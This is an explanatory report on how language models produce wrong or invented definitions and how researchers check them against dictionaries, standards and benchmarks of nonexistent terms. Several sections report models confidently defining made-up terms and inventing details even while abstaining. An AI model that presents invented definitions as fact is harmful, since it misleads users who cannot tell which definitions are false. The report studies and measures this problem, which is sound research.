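# Wrong and Invented Definitions in AI-Generated Explanations, and How They Are Checked Against Reference Sources

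## What makes a generated definition wrong?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People routinely ask these programs what a word, technical term or abbreviation means, and the programs tend to answer in the confident style of a dictionary, whether or not the answer is right. Some generated definitions are false or incomplete, and others have no basis in usage or fact. Researchers usually look for these errors by comparing a definition with a reference entry, which is the definition or article for the same word in a dictionary, encyclopedia, official vocabulary or ontology (a structured catalogue of the concepts in a field). The word or phrase being defined is called the headword, and each of its distinct meanings is called a sense.

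### What a definition does

A traditional definition gives the general class a thing belongs to (the genus) and the features that distinguish it from the rest of that class (the differentia). In *Definition*, a practical guide to defining terms, Hitchcock gives the example of a triangle, which is a plane figure (genus) bounded by three straight lines (differentia). Dictionaries often use this form, but not always. Noraset, Liang and colleagues sorted 680 dictionary definitions by hand for *Definition Modeling* (2016). Genus followed by differentia made up 85% of the definitions from WordNet, a lexical database, but only 50% of those from GCIDE, a free English dictionary. Nearly a third of the GCIDE definitions were just synonyms, such as "energy" for "activity".

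The test of whether a definition is correct also depends on its purpose. A dictionary editor reports how people use a word. Hitchcock treats such a report as a hypothesis, inferred from a large collection of actual uses, that further uses can refute. If people call a duplex a house, then "a building for a single family" is a mistaken definition of "house", even if the editor thinks the word shouldn't include duplexes.

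The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes a "real definition", which comes from investigating a thing, from a "nominal definition", which comes from investigating a term's meaning and use. A chemist who examines gold to find out what it is seeks a real definition. The two kinds can differ, as with "water is H2O", which has no possible counterexample, on a widely held view, but does not give the sense that ordinary speakers attach to "water". Hitchcock doubts that real definitions are a separate kind, and would treat the chemist's account of gold as a proposal for how chemists should use the word. The dispute matters little for checking such a definition, because the evidence comes from chemistry either way.

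Finally, a definition can be a stipulation, which sets what a term will mean. Contracts and technical standards routinely contain them. One such standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, has 5,381 definitions for systems and software engineering, and *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) uses it as the source of truth. Hitchcock holds that a stipulation can be wise or unwise but not true or false. A report of someone else's stipulation can be true or false, however, and a language model gives such a report when a user asks what a term means in a given standard. The model's answer is wrong if it gives a different meaning from the standard's text, even if that meaning is in popular use.

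Ordinary usage is a poor guide to meanings that a document sets for itself. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in Exhibit A. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra was given the clause on reporting misuse of the Trademarks but not the definition, and it wrongly answered a question about a similar name that was not in the exhibit. It answered correctly when it was also given the definition. Wu and Xiao also wrote 761 questions about the made-up vocabularies of a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 70% right with no definition and 97% with the source's own definition. It got 71% when it first wrote its own explanation of the term from general knowledge.

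Two definitions can differ and both be right, even under a single test of correctness. Hitchcock compares four dictionaries' definitions of "clock" and argues that all four would be accurate with small corrections. If a generated definition differs from the reference entry, that is therefore a reason to check it more closely, but not proof that it is wrong.

### The solar eclipse

A reference entry might define "solar eclipse" as "an event in which the Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun". The genus is "event" and the rest is differentia. Three other definitions show that wording may reveal little about whether a definition is correct.

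| Definition to check | Verdict |
|---|---|
| an event in which the Earth passes between the Moon and the Sun | Wrong: this describes a lunar eclipse |
| an event in which a body passes between the Earth and the Sun | Too broad: a transit of Venus also fits |
| blocking of sunlight by the lunar disc, for viewers on our planet | Correct |

The version with Moon and Earth swapped contains the same thirteen words as the reference in a different order, while the correct paraphrase shares only "the" with the reference. Any method that scores a definition by its resemblance to a reference could therefore rate the wrong definition above the correct one.

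Ejaz and colleagues created errors of both sorts from the ISO vocabulary. In one procedure, they deleted a qualifying phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the standard's definition of a hyperparameter as a variable that fixes "the structure of a neural network" and how it is trained. In the other, they replaced key words with related ones, such as "the terms" with "the relation" in the definition of an ontology. They also swapped technical pairs such as "source" and "target". The altered definitions had to remain plausible to a non-expert, since casual usage produces similar errors.

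The eclipse reference is also flawed, because it is accurate only if the reader takes "between" to mean directly between. The Moon passes roughly between the Earth and the Sun every month, at new moon, but usually isn't exactly in line with them.

### The kinds of error

A definition is too broad if it fits things the headword does not cover. Hitchcock's example is defining "ravenous" as "hungry", which includes people who are only mildly hungry. Noraset and colleagues, working with recurrent neural networks (a forerunner of today's models), found that 30% of their 140 faulty definitions were too broad, such as "a person who is a member of a ship" for "captain". The fault was still common some years later. *Enriching Word Usage Graphs with Cluster Definitions* (2024) lists 15 too-broad definitions, 41% of its faulty English ones.

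A definition is too narrow if it excludes something the headword covers. Published dictionaries make this mistake too. One of the four definitions of "clock" that Hitchcock compares excludes anything "designed to be worn or carried about", and so excludes travel alarm clocks. Defining "gesticulate" as "wave" is both too narrow, because it excludes an exaggerated nod, and too broad, because it includes an ordinary wave.

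Confusion with a related term is more dangerous, because most of the definition may be correct. The swapped eclipse is one example. Another is "not directed to the center", which the networks of Noraset and colleagues generated for "inward". *Graphine* (2021) reports a medical case in which the generated definition of hyperplasia described a reduction instead of an increase. The program had drawn on the entry for hypoplasia, a neighbouring term in the ontology with the opposite meaning.

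A generated definition can fit the headword but give the wrong sense for the context. The German verb *abbauen*, for example, can mean to reduce something or dismantle a structure. Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models*, found that one of their models, mT0DefGen, had swapped these two senses. Someone who checked only whether a dictionary lists the meaning under *abbauen* could have accepted the wrong definition.

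A circular definition uses the headword to explain itself, as in Fedorova and colleagues' example, "a table is a sort of a table". Such a definition is useless even though it isn't false. But a definition can repeat part of the term it defines without being circular. Hitchcock defends a definition of "valid argument" that contains the word "argument", because the word that needs explaining is "valid".

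Some definitions have a correct core and a false addition. Fedorova and colleagues illustrate factual mistakes with a definition of the Eurasian jay as "a bird of the Felidae family". The jay is a bird, but Felidae is the cat family. Such an addition is easy to miss in a longer definition because the reader may already have recognised the core as right.

An invented definition has no basis in usage or fact. The headword may be real, as in Hitchcock's imagined case of someone reporting that the French *fastidieux* means "fastidious" (it means "tedious"). The headword may also be invented, like "tendles", supposedly a synonym of "handles". Either kind of definition can look credible. *Enriching Word Usage Graphs with Cluster Definitions* quotes a generated definition of "gas" as a natural fluid, "a mixture of air and nitrogen", which is worded like a dictionary entry but is meaningless.

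Researchers classify these errors differently, which alone makes totals from different studies hard to compare. Fedorova and colleagues put factual mistakes, wrong senses and definitions of the wrong breadth into one category, "adequacy", and count circularity separately. Noraset and colleagues use seven types, including one called simply "incorrect".

### Contradicted, unsupported, "hallucinated"

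Suppose a model adds to the eclipse definition that the Moon casts a shadow on the Earth and that the eclipse lasts a week. The reference entry supports neither statement, although the first is true and the second is false. The claim that the Earth passes between the Moon and the Sun is contradicted, because it conflicts with the entry. A checker who has only the entry can identify the contradiction but cannot tell which of the two unsupported additions is true.

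Much of the research on these errors calls them "hallucinations", a word whose meaning has shifted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, find an earlier use in a 2017 paper on turning data into text. Researchers studying automatic summarization then applied the word to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which a reader cannot verify from it.

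As models began to answer questions without a source document, "hallucination" came to mean falsehood more generally. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, a "plausible but false or misleading response". Other papers keep both meanings. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which are unfaithful to the user's input. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a typology of errors in answers about scholarly papers, lists "inventing or wrongly defining terms and acronyms" as one form of hallucination. Norman and colleagues use the term most broadly, for any statement without qualifying language that an expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. An accurate definition with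 no adequate source could therefore count as a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues argue that these definitions disagree mainly about what to take as true. Given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", a model might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summaries would call the reply a hallucination, because it contradicts the supplied text, and a researcher on general questions would call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a reference world *W* (the source of truth), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. Each atomic claim *c*, a short statement carrying one fact, in the response to an input *x* then receives one of three values:

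*T*(*x*, *c*) = true, false or unknown, given *W* and *P*.

The response is a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false. An unknown claim does not make it a hallucination. In the eclipse example, the claim about the shadow is unknown when *W* is the one-line entry and true when *W* is an astronomy textbook, even though the model's words are the same.

The scheme has limits, some of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. No complete reference world exists for open-ended questions, so evaluators must use a bounded source, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, and measure consistency with that source. The choice of policy can be subjective where sources disagree. The scheme also fits definitions imperfectly, because a true statement can fail as a definition. "In a solar eclipse, a body passes between the Earth and the Sun" and "The Eurasian jay is a small bird" are both true,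 but they are too broad to define their subjects. A count of hallucinations in this sense would miss many such definitions and most circular ones.

The contract case is also hard to classify because an answer based on the ordinary meaning of "Trademarks" agrees with the clause the model saw and is wrong only under the contract as a whole. Wu and Xiao give this error its own category, the missing local definition.

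### How prediction produces a well-formed definition

Noraset and colleagues set out the mechanism in its simplest form. Their model assigned a probability to a definition *D* of a headword *w\** by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the headword and on the words before it:

*p*(*D* | *w\**) = ∏ *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁, *w\**)

Many of the words in a definition hardly depend on the headword. Dictionaries are full of stock openings such as "the act of" and "of or pertaining to", which a program can learn from other entries. To test what happens without knowledge of the headword, Noraset and colleagues replaced each word's numerical representation, which normally carries information about how people use the word, with random numbers. The network still produced definitions in dictionary style, such as "to make a loud noise" for "creek" and "of or pertaining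 to the middle" for "mathematical".

Current models are much larger and have learned from far more text, so they are unlikely to give such answers for common words. But they still learn first to predict text, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that prediction and truthful generation have different aims. For example, "sandwich" and "salad" are both good predictions after "tuna", regardless of which dish was actually served.

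Models are more likely to get a fact wrong when it is rare in their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that they seldom err on facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday. Errors are more likely with facts that follow no pattern, because a model that lacks such a fact cannot work it out from others. The paper measures exposure to this problem by the singleton rate, which is based on questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know". The measure builds on a method by Alan Turing for estimating the total probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample.

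An obscure technical term is probably like an obscure birthday in this respect, except that the parts of a word give hints about its meaning. Noraset and colleagues improved their model's predictions by about 5% when they added a component that processed the headword's spelling. The same hints can help a model make a plausible guess about a term that its training data barely covered. The model could instead abstain by saying that it does not know the term, but training may discourage this. Liu and colleagues summarise an argument that the later stages of training often grade answers only as correct or incorrect, which gives a model no credit for admitting ignorance.

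## How accurate are the definitions that language models write?

Language models have defined established English words well since at least 2023. They are much less reliable on new slang, regional words and, in some tests, ordinary words in other languages. No single error rate covers all these cases, because researchers tested different words and models and used different standards for what counts as correct.

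### Early tests on English

In *Word Definitions from Large Language Models*, Pham, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, to define 3,000 English words. These were the 1,000 most frequent words and 2,000 from four lower frequency bands, the lowest at around 50,000th place. They compared the results with definitions from WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com, using a program that converted each definition into a list of numbers. Definitions with similar meanings should have similar lists.

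Pham and colleagues then checked by hand the 50 words for which GPT-4's answer was furthest from Merriam-Webster's definition. GPT-4 had abstained on two of these words, "cordier" and "imon", and GPT-3.5 on 16. The researchers judged 47 of GPT-4's 48 definitions to be similar in meaning to the dictionary's. The exception was "Acton", which GPT-4 defined as a place and Merriam-Webster as a person. GPT-4 may have given a different sense of the word rather than a wrong definition, since Acton is also a district of London.

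These 50 may not have been the worst definitions, however, because a search for distant definitions could easily miss an error like the swapped Moon and Earth in the eclipse example. Pham and colleagues also judged the definitions themselves, and "similar" is a looser test than "correct". How many words they compared is unclear. According to the paper, 2,512 words had a definition from every source, but its table shows Merriam-Webster entries for only 2,231.

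Also in 2023, the lexicographer Robert Lew had experts rate ChatGPT's entries for 15 verbs of communication, such as "recommend". The entries imitated COBUILD, a learner's dictionary that explains each word in a full sentence. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Definitions for KBBI* (Muridan, 2025), a thesis on Indonesian definitions, quotes Lew's conclusion that ChatGPT's definitions could be "practically indistinguishable in quality" from those of trained lexicographers. But the sample was small and covered only one area of meaning. If one definition in ten were wrong, a random sample of 15 would contain no errors about a fifth of the time.

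### Words with several senses

Jakubíček and Rundell were less impressed in *The end of lexicography?* (2023), mainly because they looked at whole dictionary entries. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for entries on 99 English headwords, three times each, and compared the results with two published dictionaries. They gave examples but no error rate. ChatGPT's definitions were among its stronger points, but it divided words into senses poorly.

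One entry for "climate" listed six senses, all about the weather, and left out the figurative sense in "a climate of fear". Jakubíček and Rundell call this repetition of one sense in different words "false polysemy". An entry for "potato" had five numbered senses, including a crop, a staple food and an ingredient in alcohol. All five were true of potatoes, but they were not separate senses. The entries for "command" had no sense that fitted "truffles command a high price". The sample included no words with six or more senses, on which Jakubíček and Rundell expected ChatGPT to fail completely.

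Definitions are also harder to score when a word has many senses. Muridan took 1,199 definitions from the October 2023 update of KBBI, Indonesia's national dictionary, and gave only the headwords to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small version of Meta's Llama 3.2. A program then scored how similar each generated definition was to the dictionary's, with 1 as the highest score. The word *usai* usually means "finished", and all three models defined it that way. But the new KBBI entry was for a noun from the Alune language that means the skin of a nutmeg, so GPT-4o's definition scored 0.009 even though it correctly gave the meaning most Indonesians would expect.

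Other very common words in the update also scored badly, probably for the same reason. Pham and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in English. With one of their two prompts, the average distance between GPT-4's definitions and Merriam-Webster's was 0.37 for the most frequent words and 0.29 for both medium-frequency and rare words. Common words tend to have more senses, so two accurate definitions are more likely to describe different senses.

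### Languages other than English

Some wrong senses come from English. Jakubíček and Rundell asked ChatGPT, in Czech, for an entry on *stát*, which means "state" in the sense of a country. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included the sense "condition", which the English word has but the Czech noun lacks. About 92% of the training text for their predecessor, GPT-3, was in English.

In *Out-of-the-Box GPTs for Lexicography*, de Schryver (2025) found similar errors in Portuguese. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly defined *banco* as a financial institution, but added the sense "riverbank", for which Portuguese uses another word. It also invented a verb *banco*, with conjugations. Two professors in Brazil thought the entry looked rather good until de Schryver questioned them. In Swahili, the model confused *paka*, "cat", with an unrelated verb meaning "smear". De Schryver suspects that the model produced its analysis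 in English and then mapped it onto the other language. The examples fit that explanation but are too few to give an error rate, and they come from a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

Marrese-Taylor, Shimomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Definition Modeling*, measured the gap between languages. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral, two fairly small models from 2023, five sample definitions each before asking them to write their own. Native speakers then rated the models' definitions for 200 words in each language on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters also scored the dictionaries' definitions.

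| Language | Llama 2 | Mistral | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.83 | 4.71 | 4.93 |
| French | 2.72 | 2.13 | 4.97 |
| Spanish | 2.30 | 1.82 | 4.57 |
| German | 2.05 | 1.95 | 3.83 |
| Portuguese | 1.81 | 1.35 | 2.97 |

Marrese-Taylor and colleagues used only words with a single definition in the dictionary, so multiple senses are unlikely to explain the gap. Answers in the wrong language probably explain part of the gap in German, where Llama 2 replied in German only 60% of the time. But in French, it used the right language 97% of the time and still averaged only 2.72.

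The comparison has weaknesses. English and German had one rater each, so the difference between their scores depends on two people's standards. The low score for the Portuguese dictionary suggests that its definitions were a poor reference. Raters complained that some dictionaries often gave only a synonym. Marrese-Taylor and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a newer model, only with automatic measures and not with human raters.

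Some results outside English are strong. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026) reports scores of at least 92.1 out of 100 on four criteria for a Japanese learner's dictionary, although an automated judge assigned the scores.

### New words

New words are often rare in or missing from a model's training data. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 1,127 Chinese buzzwords for *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*. One is "0 frame startup", a gaming term for a move that needs no preparation. People now use it for any action taken without delay. GPT-4 rated the accuracy of each generated definition on a scale from 1 to 5.

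GPT-4o averaged 2.05 when given only the buzzword and 2.50 when also given social media posts that used it. The highest score, 3.04, came from having the model draft definitions from six angles, such as the speaker's intention, and then combine them. Scores were lower for buzzwords that were new to the models. The reference definitions may contain errors, because a language model condensed them from descriptions on buzzword websites before the researchers refined them.

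*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms (new words, or old ones with new meanings). The models had to define each expression without seeing it in use. A version of the Chinese model Qwen3 marked each definition right or wrong. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 95% of a sample of 1,000. The best model was China's Kimi-K2.5. Native speakers who knew internet slang did the same task on a sample of the expressions.

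| Type of expression | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.7% | 50.9% | 85.6% |
| Initials of Chinese words in Latin letters | 76.6% | 47.4% | 91.0% |
| Initials of English words | 79.3% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Old words with new meanings | 67.1% | 54.9% | 83.0% |
| Foreign borrowings | 61.7% | 42.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.1 was almost as good as Kimi-K2.5 on English initials but far behind on Chinese ones, such as *yyds* ("forever legendary"), so it had more trouble with Chinese conventions than with abbreviations in general. Most of the smaller models scored below 40% overall, and the smallest, a version of Llama 3.2, scored 5%.

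The table somewhat overstates the human advantage, because the sample for people contained a larger share of the types they found easy than the full list did. If the shares had matched, people would have scored about 83% overall. The judge also marked some definitions of borrowings wrong because they gave the right meaning but not the language of origin. Zhao and colleagues turned off the extended reasoning that some of the models can do before answering, which may have lowered those models' scores.

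The Korean results look better. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 words that first appeared in Korean news between 2020 and 2024. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.49 out of 10 with the word alone and 8.69 with an example of its use. The automated judge, Google's Gemini, gave marks for fluency as well as meaning, so these scores are not percentages of correct definitions. A lexicographer who checked 250 of GPT-5.4's definitions gave slightly lower marks on average. The Korean words were also probably easier than the Chinese ones. Lee and colleagues took them from newspapers and excluded expressions confined to particular groups, whereas many of the Chinese expressions came from websites about memes.

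Scores fell steadily for words from later years when the models had no example sentence, and the decline was smaller when they had one. Training cut-offs explain only part of the decline, since most of the models came out after most of the words had appeared. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rarity of new words in the training data also contributes.

How much an example helps seems to depend on the example. Zhao and colleagues retested GPT-5.1, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1,058 expressions that all three had defined wrongly. Given one example sentence, the models defined 37–50% of them correctly, and given three, 53–67%. But a language model that had been given the reference definitions wrote these sentences, so they may have revealed more of the meaning than ordinary use would. Huang and colleagues supplied real posts and found a smaller improvement, but the two studies used different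 scoring, so their results cannot be compared directly.

Information about usage can also help people. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Rudinger, Ki and colleagues (2026) asked 234 non-native speakers of English to write messages with new slang such as "delulu". Native speakers rated the messages higher when participants had read GPT-4.1's explanation of a word's meaning and use than when they had no help.

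### Rare, regional and technical words

Findings differ on how much a word's rarity affects accuracy. Pham and colleagues found no consistent penalty for rare English words, whereas Muridan's lowest scores were for words that never occurred in a large collection of Indonesian web text. But "rare" has a different meaning in each study. Pham and colleagues kept only words with published definitions, so even their rare words were probably in the models' training data. Muridan's list included many words from Indonesia's more than 700 regional languages, some of which have little written text online.

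A word can also be rare in one language but easy to work out from another. *Astrofilia* did not occur in the Indonesian collection, yet GPT-4o's definition scored 0.83, probably because the word resembles the English "astrophilia". *Tapahosut*, from a language of the Minahasa region, has no such resemblance to an English word and scored -0.02. Across the list, GPT-4o averaged 0.51, Gemini 0.46 and Llama 0.35. For GPT-4o, words labelled with a language of origin scored 0.26 lower than words with no special label.

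Technical terms scored slightly higher than unlabelled words with all three models. Jakubíček and Rundell likewise found that ChatGPT defined "carbon cycle" well in every version they generated. This is probably because technical terms often have a single sense, and textbooks and encyclopedias explain them at length. Abbreviations were harder. Gemini invented a definition for FIK, the Indonesian abbreviation for a faculty of health sciences, defining it as "imagination; daydream".

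These results provide little evidence about precise definitions in medicine or law. The technical terms came from general dictionaries, and a similarity score can be high even if a definition lacks an essential condition.

Muridan also asked nine Indonesian speakers, two of them linguists who had contributed to KBBI, to compare GPT-4o's definitions with the dictionary's. On a scale from -2 to 2, they gave GPT-4o an average of 0.90 and KBBI 0.51 over eight words. They also preferred GPT-4o's definitions for eight of ten other words. They favoured GPT-4o's definitions even for words labelled with a language of origin, the group where those definitions had matched the dictionary worst.

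One explanation is that KBBI's definitions were sometimes poor, which would also make them a poor reference for the similarity scores. Another is that the raters rewarded clear writing, since someone who does not know a regional word cannot easily tell whether a clear definition of it is correct. Only four of the words the raters saw came from this group, and two of those, *somen* and "baby boomer", are internationally known terms from Japanese and English. The ratings are therefore not enough to determine whether GPT-4o was accurate on regional vocabulary.

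### The choice of words

Several of these studies excluded words that were likely to be difficult. Pham and colleagues dropped words that any of their sources failed to define, and Marrese-Taylor and colleagues dropped words with more than one definition. Zhao and colleagues removed expressions with fewer than five posts on RedNote, a Chinese social network. They had good reasons, such as the need for a reliable reference entry. But people tend to look up words they don't know, so the excluded words may be common in real requests.

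Lists of new slang or new dictionary entries have the opposite bias, because they leave out most of the vocabulary that models define easily. None of these studies sampled its words from what users actually ask. GPT-5.1's 51% success rate on Chinese neologisms and GPT-4's 47 acceptable definitions out of 48 therefore do not show how often either model defines words correctly in general use.

Average scores also don't show how serious the errors are. An average of 3 out of 5 could mean that every definition was mediocre, or that half were excellent and half were false. The second case is more dangerous for a reader who cannot tell which definitions are false.

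Testing only one answer per word can mislead too, because ChatGPT may answer the same question differently each time. Jakubíček and Rundell found faults in one version of an entry that were absent from others. Zhao and colleagues generated only one definition per expression, with settings that always select the most probable next word, so their scores do not measure how often a model would define the same word correctly one time and wrongly another.

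## What do models say when asked to define a term that does not exist?

Language models often define terms that do not exist, even though most will doubt the same terms if the user asks whether they are real. Invented terms make a convenient test because every confident definition of them is wrong. The checker needs no reference entry and only has to check whether the model gave a definition or abstained. This avoids the multiple senses and poor dictionary entries that made many scores for real words hard to interpret. The difficulty is making sure that the term has no meaning.

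### An early test

In *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) had GPT-3.5 make up 50 terms in each of 20 topics, such as "Turbo-jump dribble" for basketball. They searched the web for each term in quotation marks and dropped any that returned a result, which left 790 of the 1,000. GPT-3.5 then wrote questions that linked an invented term to a real one from Wikipedia. An automated judge counted an answer as valid only if it mentioned both terms, did not accept the invented one as real, and used the real one correctly.

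GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to 5.7% of these questions and Llama 2 70B to 5.6%. OpenAI and Meta have long since replaced both models. An answer that rejected the invented term still failed if it got the real term wrong, so the scores don't show how often either model would have invented a definition when simply asked for one.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also asked control questions that contained only real terms. GPT-3.5 denied that a real term existed, or used it in a different sense from Wikipedia's, in 22% of its answers, and Llama 2 did so in 30%. A model can therefore accept nearly every invented term and still reject or misuse real ones.

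### How PhantomBench works

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models with a much larger collection of 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and the rest are names of events, places and creative works.

A program made the nonexistent terms out of real ones. It cut up words from specialist vocabularies and joined the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with other words, some real and some blended, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Other results included "pericline circuit" and "hemophilia lymphoma". To make names, the program attached a distinctive word or phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

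Jung and Gonen then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared. This removed 28% of the 109,573 candidates. They also removed some of the names that repeated the same pattern too often.

Jung and Gonen asked whether the term existed in some questions and implied that it did in others, by asking what it meant, when it originated or where it was discovered. For some terms, they also asked about etymology, uses and related concepts.

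Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer abstained. An answer counted as an abstention if it admitted not knowing the term, asked for context or suggested that the user meant something else. A guess based on the term's parts also counted if the answer made the uncertainty clear. Any answer that treated the term as real without enough caveats counted as an invention. Jung and Gonen compared the judge with four people on 120 answers and found that it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. But recognising an abstention is easier than recognising a wrong definition, so this result does not show that the same judge could check definitions of real words.

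### Asking for a meaning

Six small open models answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they treated the invented concept as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The models differed greatly, with Gemma 3 12B inventing a meaning 87% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B only 11%. Without Gemma 3 12B, the average for questions about meaning would be about 23%.

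Jung and Gonen gave more models a sample of 1,060 terms. The table shows how often some of them treated a term as real.

| Model | Asked if it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled version) | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
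| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash defined 41.6% of the terms but accepted only 6.3% as real when asked directly, so it defined at least a third of the terms without accepting them as real. It did no better than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash, which defined 37.0%. All the commercial models tested were Google's, so the results are little evidence of how OpenAI's or Anthropic's models behave.

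One explanation is that "What does X mean?" presupposes that X means something, and models tend to accept the user's assumptions. But asking when a term originated makes the same assumption, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted it for fewer than 1% of the terms, while Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted it for 14%. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places allow fewer plausible answers than questions about meaning. The parts of a term probably matter too, because they often hint at a meaning but rarely at a date.

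Such hints also make some inventions less serious than others. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor would probably take the phrase to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug. If a model gave this definition without a caveat, the benchmark would count it as an invention, even though the model had interpreted the words sensibly. "Entermolecule chemistry" has no such reading. The 41.6% may include both kinds of answer, which the benchmark does not separate.

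### Reasoning, size and specialist training

Models that reason at length before answering did well when asked whether a term existed but badly when asked what it meant. This doesn't prove that reasoning was the cause, because Jung and Gonen did not compare these models with otherwise identical ones that answered immediately.

More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its rate of invented meanings fell from 54.8% at the low reasoning setting to 41.0% at the medium one. But at the medium setting, the model ran out of space before finishing about a fifth of its answers, and Jung and Gonen left those out of the rate. If all the missing answers had contained invented meanings, the rate would have been about 53%, almost the same as at the low setting.

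Larger models did not consistently invent fewer meanings. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of invented meanings fell from 22.8% in the smallest model to 8.0% in the second largest, then rose to 13.7% in the largest. Llama 3.3 70B invented meanings almost twice as often as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model may have more related terms to draw on when producing a convincing definition, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

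Specialist training had mixed effects too. Averaged over the four main questions, MedGemma, a medical model, treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90% for the general model Google based it on. But BioMistral, another medical model, did worse than its general counterpart (76% compared with 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM (90% compared with 64%).

An answer that abstains can still contain false statements, which an evaluation that counts only abstentions would miss. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of the 64 contained something false or non-existent. An answer from Qwen 3 8B, for example, expressed doubt that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a made-up incident in which a derailment near Atlanta's airport grounded a Delta plane.

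### Invented terms and rare ones

Few people will ask about invented terms such as entermolecule chemistry, so tests that use them matter more if a model treats them much like real terms that barely appeared in its training data. Jung and Gonen found some evidence that this happens. They compared invented terms and names with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across eight models and several kinds of question, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only at 0.31 with those for common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, whereas for common ones they more often treated the term as real but declined to give a date or place.

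This comparison shows when models abstain, but not whether their answers are correct. Any definition of an invented term is wrong, but a definition of a rare term may be correct, so the 41.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash does not estimate how often it defines rare terms wrongly.

A search of Dolma also cannot prove that a term does not exist, because the collection ends in 2023 and a term can be in use without appearing in it. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check a sample of 2,260 concepts, and it flagged 4.6% as real. A separate check found that 6.9% had a variant in Dolma, such as a different form of one of the words. Removing either group changed the results by less than two percentage points.

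A model may also define a different term without telling the user. Jung and Gonen give the example of "deathinducing excitation", which a model can replace with the real term "death-inducing signaling complex". The definition may be accurate for the real term, but a user could easily take it for a definition of the original phrase.

### Made-up idioms

Idioms are a harder case because nobody can tell from the words alone whether an idiom exists. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, created 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs. Some changed one word of a real expression, such as replacing the moon with the sun in "the moon won't stay behind the clouds". Others imitated the structure of proverbs or mentioned historical figures and customs. Two native speakers checked that the expressions were not in dictionaries or ordinary use.

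Hosseini and colleagues asked six models whether each idiom was real and, separately, whether it was fake. GPT-4.1 did best, accepting 21.5% of the fakes as real with one wording and 7.5% with the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 78.5% and 45%, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% and 3.5%. According to the paper's main text, asking whether an idiom was fake gave the worse results, but the appendix reverses which question gave which results. In either case, DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself on 61.5% of the idioms by giving the same yes-or-no reply to opposite questions. Its 3.5% rate is therefore poor evidence that it could distinguish real idioms from fake ones.

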